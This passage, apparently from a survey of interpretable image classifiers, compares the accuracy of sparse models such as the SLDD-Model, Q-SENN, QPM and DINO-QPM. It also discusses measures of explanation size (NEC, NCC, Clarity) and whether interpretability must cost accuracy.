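| NABirds | 555 | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1% | 76.7% | 72.8% |

When the full pool of features is available, limiting each class to a short list lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On ImageNet the sparse model was slightly more accurate, perhaps because of its additional training. Also limiting the pool to 50 features increases the loss to between 1.3 and 3.3 points, and the loss grows with the number of classes. One plausible reason is that more classes then share each feature, with an average of ten aircraft types per feature compared with 100 ImageNet classes. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and five datasets are too few to establish the cause.

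The results differ for other networks. With Inception-v3 on CUB-2011, short lists lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 80.3%, and the small pool lowered it further to 78.3%. With DenseNet121, short lists lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9%, and the small pool raised it slightly to 83.1%.

Keeping explanations brief, then, barely lowers a ResNet50's accuracy. The loss comes from keeping the pool small enough to study and having many classes share its features, since a model with a large pool tends to learn features that each detect a single class. A pool of intermediate size recovers most of the loss. *Q-SENN* reports that on cropped bird pictures, raising the pool from 50 to 202 features increased accuracy from 84.7% to 86.4%, close to the 86.6% that *QPM* gives for the dense baseline. However, understanding the whole model would then mean examining four times as many features.

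### Shrinking the pool and the lists further

When Norrenbrock and colleagues gradually reduced the SLDD-Model's pool of features, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply. Where the steep decline began depended on the dataset. Shortening the lists to as few as five features per class hardly affected accuracy.

Small pools fail because each feature has to be assigned to too many species. If 200 species each get five features from a pool of 20, each feature is assigned to 50 species on average, and few visible properties are shared by exactly the right 50. The number of possible lists is not the problem, since 20 features allow 15,504 different lists of five. Very short lists do run out of combinations. A pool of 50 features allows 19,600 lists of three and 1,225 lists of two, but only 50 lists of one. A model with unequal weights, such as the SLDD-Model, can still separate two classes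 with the same list, but QPM cannot.

A better choice of features matters most when there are few of them. On CUB-2011 with a pool of 20 features, *QPM* reports that choosing the features and lists together improves accuracy by up to 1.5 points over the older methods. With 50 features, the gain over Q-SENN is 0.4 points.

DINO-QPM loses even less accuracy with small pools. Its accuracy varied by less than one point across all the pool sizes and list lengths tested. Its advantages over a ResNet50 are that it starts from DINOv2's rich representations and that a small four-layer network rearranges them before the decision layer. But a larger foundation model does not necessarily help. On CUB-2011, accuracy was 83.4% with the small version of DINOv2, 88.3% with the base version and 86.5% with the large one.

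FaCT, which limits the number of active dictionary entries in each grid cell, loses less than three points of accuracy on ImageNet. The SLDD-Model loses a similar amount, but FaCT's restriction is much looser, since one photograph can still activate hundreds of entries. However, FaCT leaves the original network frozen, whereas the SLDD-Model needs fine-tuning to come this close to its baseline.

### Measuring the size of an explanation

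Comparing accuracy at equal explanation length requires a measure of length. The number of features per class works for QPM, but it is not very informative for models like FaCT, whose weights change with the image. A fair comparison of concept bottleneck models also has to account for length, because a model with many concepts can gain accuracy through leakage.

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class, in 2024 to control for this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* generalises it to the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which describes single decisions. NCC counts how many of the largest contributions to a score it takes to reach a set share of the total, such as 95%. A model's NCC is the average over many images.

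Neither number depends on whether the concepts are really in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a measure that does. For an image with $M$ possible concepts, they calculate

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{active concepts}}{M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active concepts that are present}}{\text{active concepts}}$$

and average both over the dataset. Clarity is the harmonic mean of these two averages and the classification accuracy:

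$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}$$

They use precision because the more familiar measure, the share of all concepts labelled correctly, gives a high score to a model that predicts almost no concepts. If a photograph shows 5 of 100 concepts, a model that marks all 100 as absent is 95% correct.

Suppose that a model has ten concepts and gives these contributions to the "goldfinch" score of one photograph:

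| Concept | In the photograph? | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | yes | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Black cap | yes | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| White wing bar | yes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Red legs | no | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Striped tail | no | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Five others | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class has five non-zero weights, so its NEC is 5. The two largest contributions make up 90% of the total of 10, and the three largest make up 96%, so NCC at a 95% threshold is 3. Four of the ten concepts are active, which gives a sparsity of 0.6. Three of those four are in the photograph, so precision is 0.75. If this photograph is typical and the model classifies 85% of photographs correctly, Clarity is 0.72.

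NEC counts the striped tail although it played no part in this decision. NCC leaves it out, but also leaves out the red legs, a mistake that a reader might want to know about. A more serious problem is that NCC improves when fewer features supply most of the score. If a single goldfinch detector supplied all ten points, NCC would be 1, the best possible value. Five equal contributions would give an NCC of 5, because four of them cover only 80%. The dependence score in *Q-SENN* penalises this concentration, so a low NCC can mean either a concise explanation or an uninformative one.

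A model that used the wrong concepts would get a lower Clarity score. If the yellow breast and the black cap were not in the photograph, precision would fall to 0.25 and Clarity to 0.44, while NCC would still be 3. An ordinary average of the three components would fall only to 0.57. Clarity falls further because it is a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lowest value.

But Clarity doesn't account for how much each concept contributes. If the red legs supplied 6 points and the yellow breast 0.4, the explanation would be mostly wrong and Clarity would still be 0.72. Clarity also depends on the length of the concept list. Adding 90 concepts that never become active would raise sparsity from 0.6 to 0.96 and Clarity from 0.72 to 0.84 without changing the explanation. Precision requires annotated concepts, so nobody can compute Clarity for the unnamed features of an SLDD-Model or a QPM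 without deciding what those features stand for.

Panousis and Marcos report that in a user study, Clarity matched people's trust more closely than its separate components or other standard ways of combining them. Trust is a doubtful standard, because simple heat maps raised people's trust in the Oregon State group's studies without helping them predict the network's output. Comparing Clarity with how well people predict a model's decisions would be more informative.

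### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

The best-known argument against a necessary trade-off comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to design ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she observes that for tabular data with meaningful variables, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. More generally, she argues that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably includes one that people can understand. An understandable model may even become more accurate, because people can see its mistakes and correct the data. Rudin accepts that finding such a model can take considerable computation and expertise.

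The first argument against her is that networks with five features per class are a subset of all networks with the same earlier layers, so the best of them cannot fit the training data better than the best unrestricted network. The same is true of any other restriction. On new data, a restriction can help by preventing the network from learning accidental patterns, but it can also exclude patterns that matter. And although a good interpretable model probably exists, training may not find it.

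The ResNet50 results support Rudin when each class uses only a few features from a large pool. With the full pool, models with five features per class lost at most 0.4 points on four of the datasets and gained 0.6 on ImageNet. The results support her less well when the pool itself is small, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot make a model arbitrarily sparse or low-dimensional and keep it competitive. However, with a pool of 50 features, the loss on ImageNet fell from 3.3 to 1.8 points between the SLDD-Model's first publication and Q-SENN, which suggests that part of the loss comes from the training method.

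Making a model sparser can improve its accuracy when the training data are misleading. *Q-SENN* reports that accuracy rises with sparsity on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds mislead the network.

DINO-QPM seems to offer stronger support, but its main comparison is with a weak baseline. It beats a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary vector by 0.4 points on the birds and 2.3 on the cars. *DINO-QPM* reports that this classifier scores below the published DINOv2 results, which used the outputs of up to four layers and could add the averaged patches. The linear classifier also lacks the small four-layer network that DINO-QPM trains. DINO-QPM beats its own dense version by ten points on the birds, but only by 1.1 on the cars. A penalty on the feature maps accounts for some of this gain, because accuracy rose considerably as the researchers increased the penalty's weight during fine-tuning.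 To isolate the effect of the short lists, they would have to train a dense model with the same penalty and for the same amount of time.

These results don't fully test Rudin's claim, because only the networks' last layer is readable. The earlier layers keep all their flexibility, so training can preserve accuracy by making the features less meaningful. Panousis and Marcos describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. In their main models, the image determines which concepts are active, and the classifier uses only those. They tried three ways of limiting the number of active concepts and compared the results with established concept bottleneck models. Methods with similar accuracy differed markedly in how well their active concepts matched the annotations, and high accuracy often came with low precision.

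In older research on zero-shot learning, where a classifier recognises unfamiliar classes from lists of attributes, optimising for classification often made the predictions of individual attributes worse. A model could also predict an attribute well, even one that is not visible, by relying on things that tend to occur with it. If the same happens to the features of a QPM, the trade-off would be between accuracy and the meaning of the features, and neither the accuracy figures nor a comparison of accuracy with the number of features would show it.

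### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labelled image benchmarks, in which each photograph has one correct class and the test photographs resemble the training ones. In one of the few exceptions, Wong's sparse layer lowered a text classifier's accuracy by only about one point, but it did not use a small pool of features or fine-tuning. Norrenbrock and colleagues call medicine a promising field for the SLDD-Model but did not test it there.

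Researchers have also used the same few test sets for years, which can influence their designs. Norrenbrock and colleagues, for example, say they remove the smallest weights because those weights did not improve test accuracy after fine-tuning. Choosing a design this way makes its reported accuracy slightly too high. The effect is probably too small to matter for a loss of three points, but it could matter for differences of a few tenths of a point.

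Average accuracy also doesn't show which classes lose accuracy. On ImageNet, Q-SENN and QPM differ by 0.1 points in average accuracy. But Q-SENN gave identical weights to both classes in each of nine pairs, so it can never predict one class from each pair. Its accuracy on those nine classes is zero, which lowers its average over 1,000 classes by at most 0.9 points. QPM avoids this problem because its rules don't allow two classes to have the same list of features.
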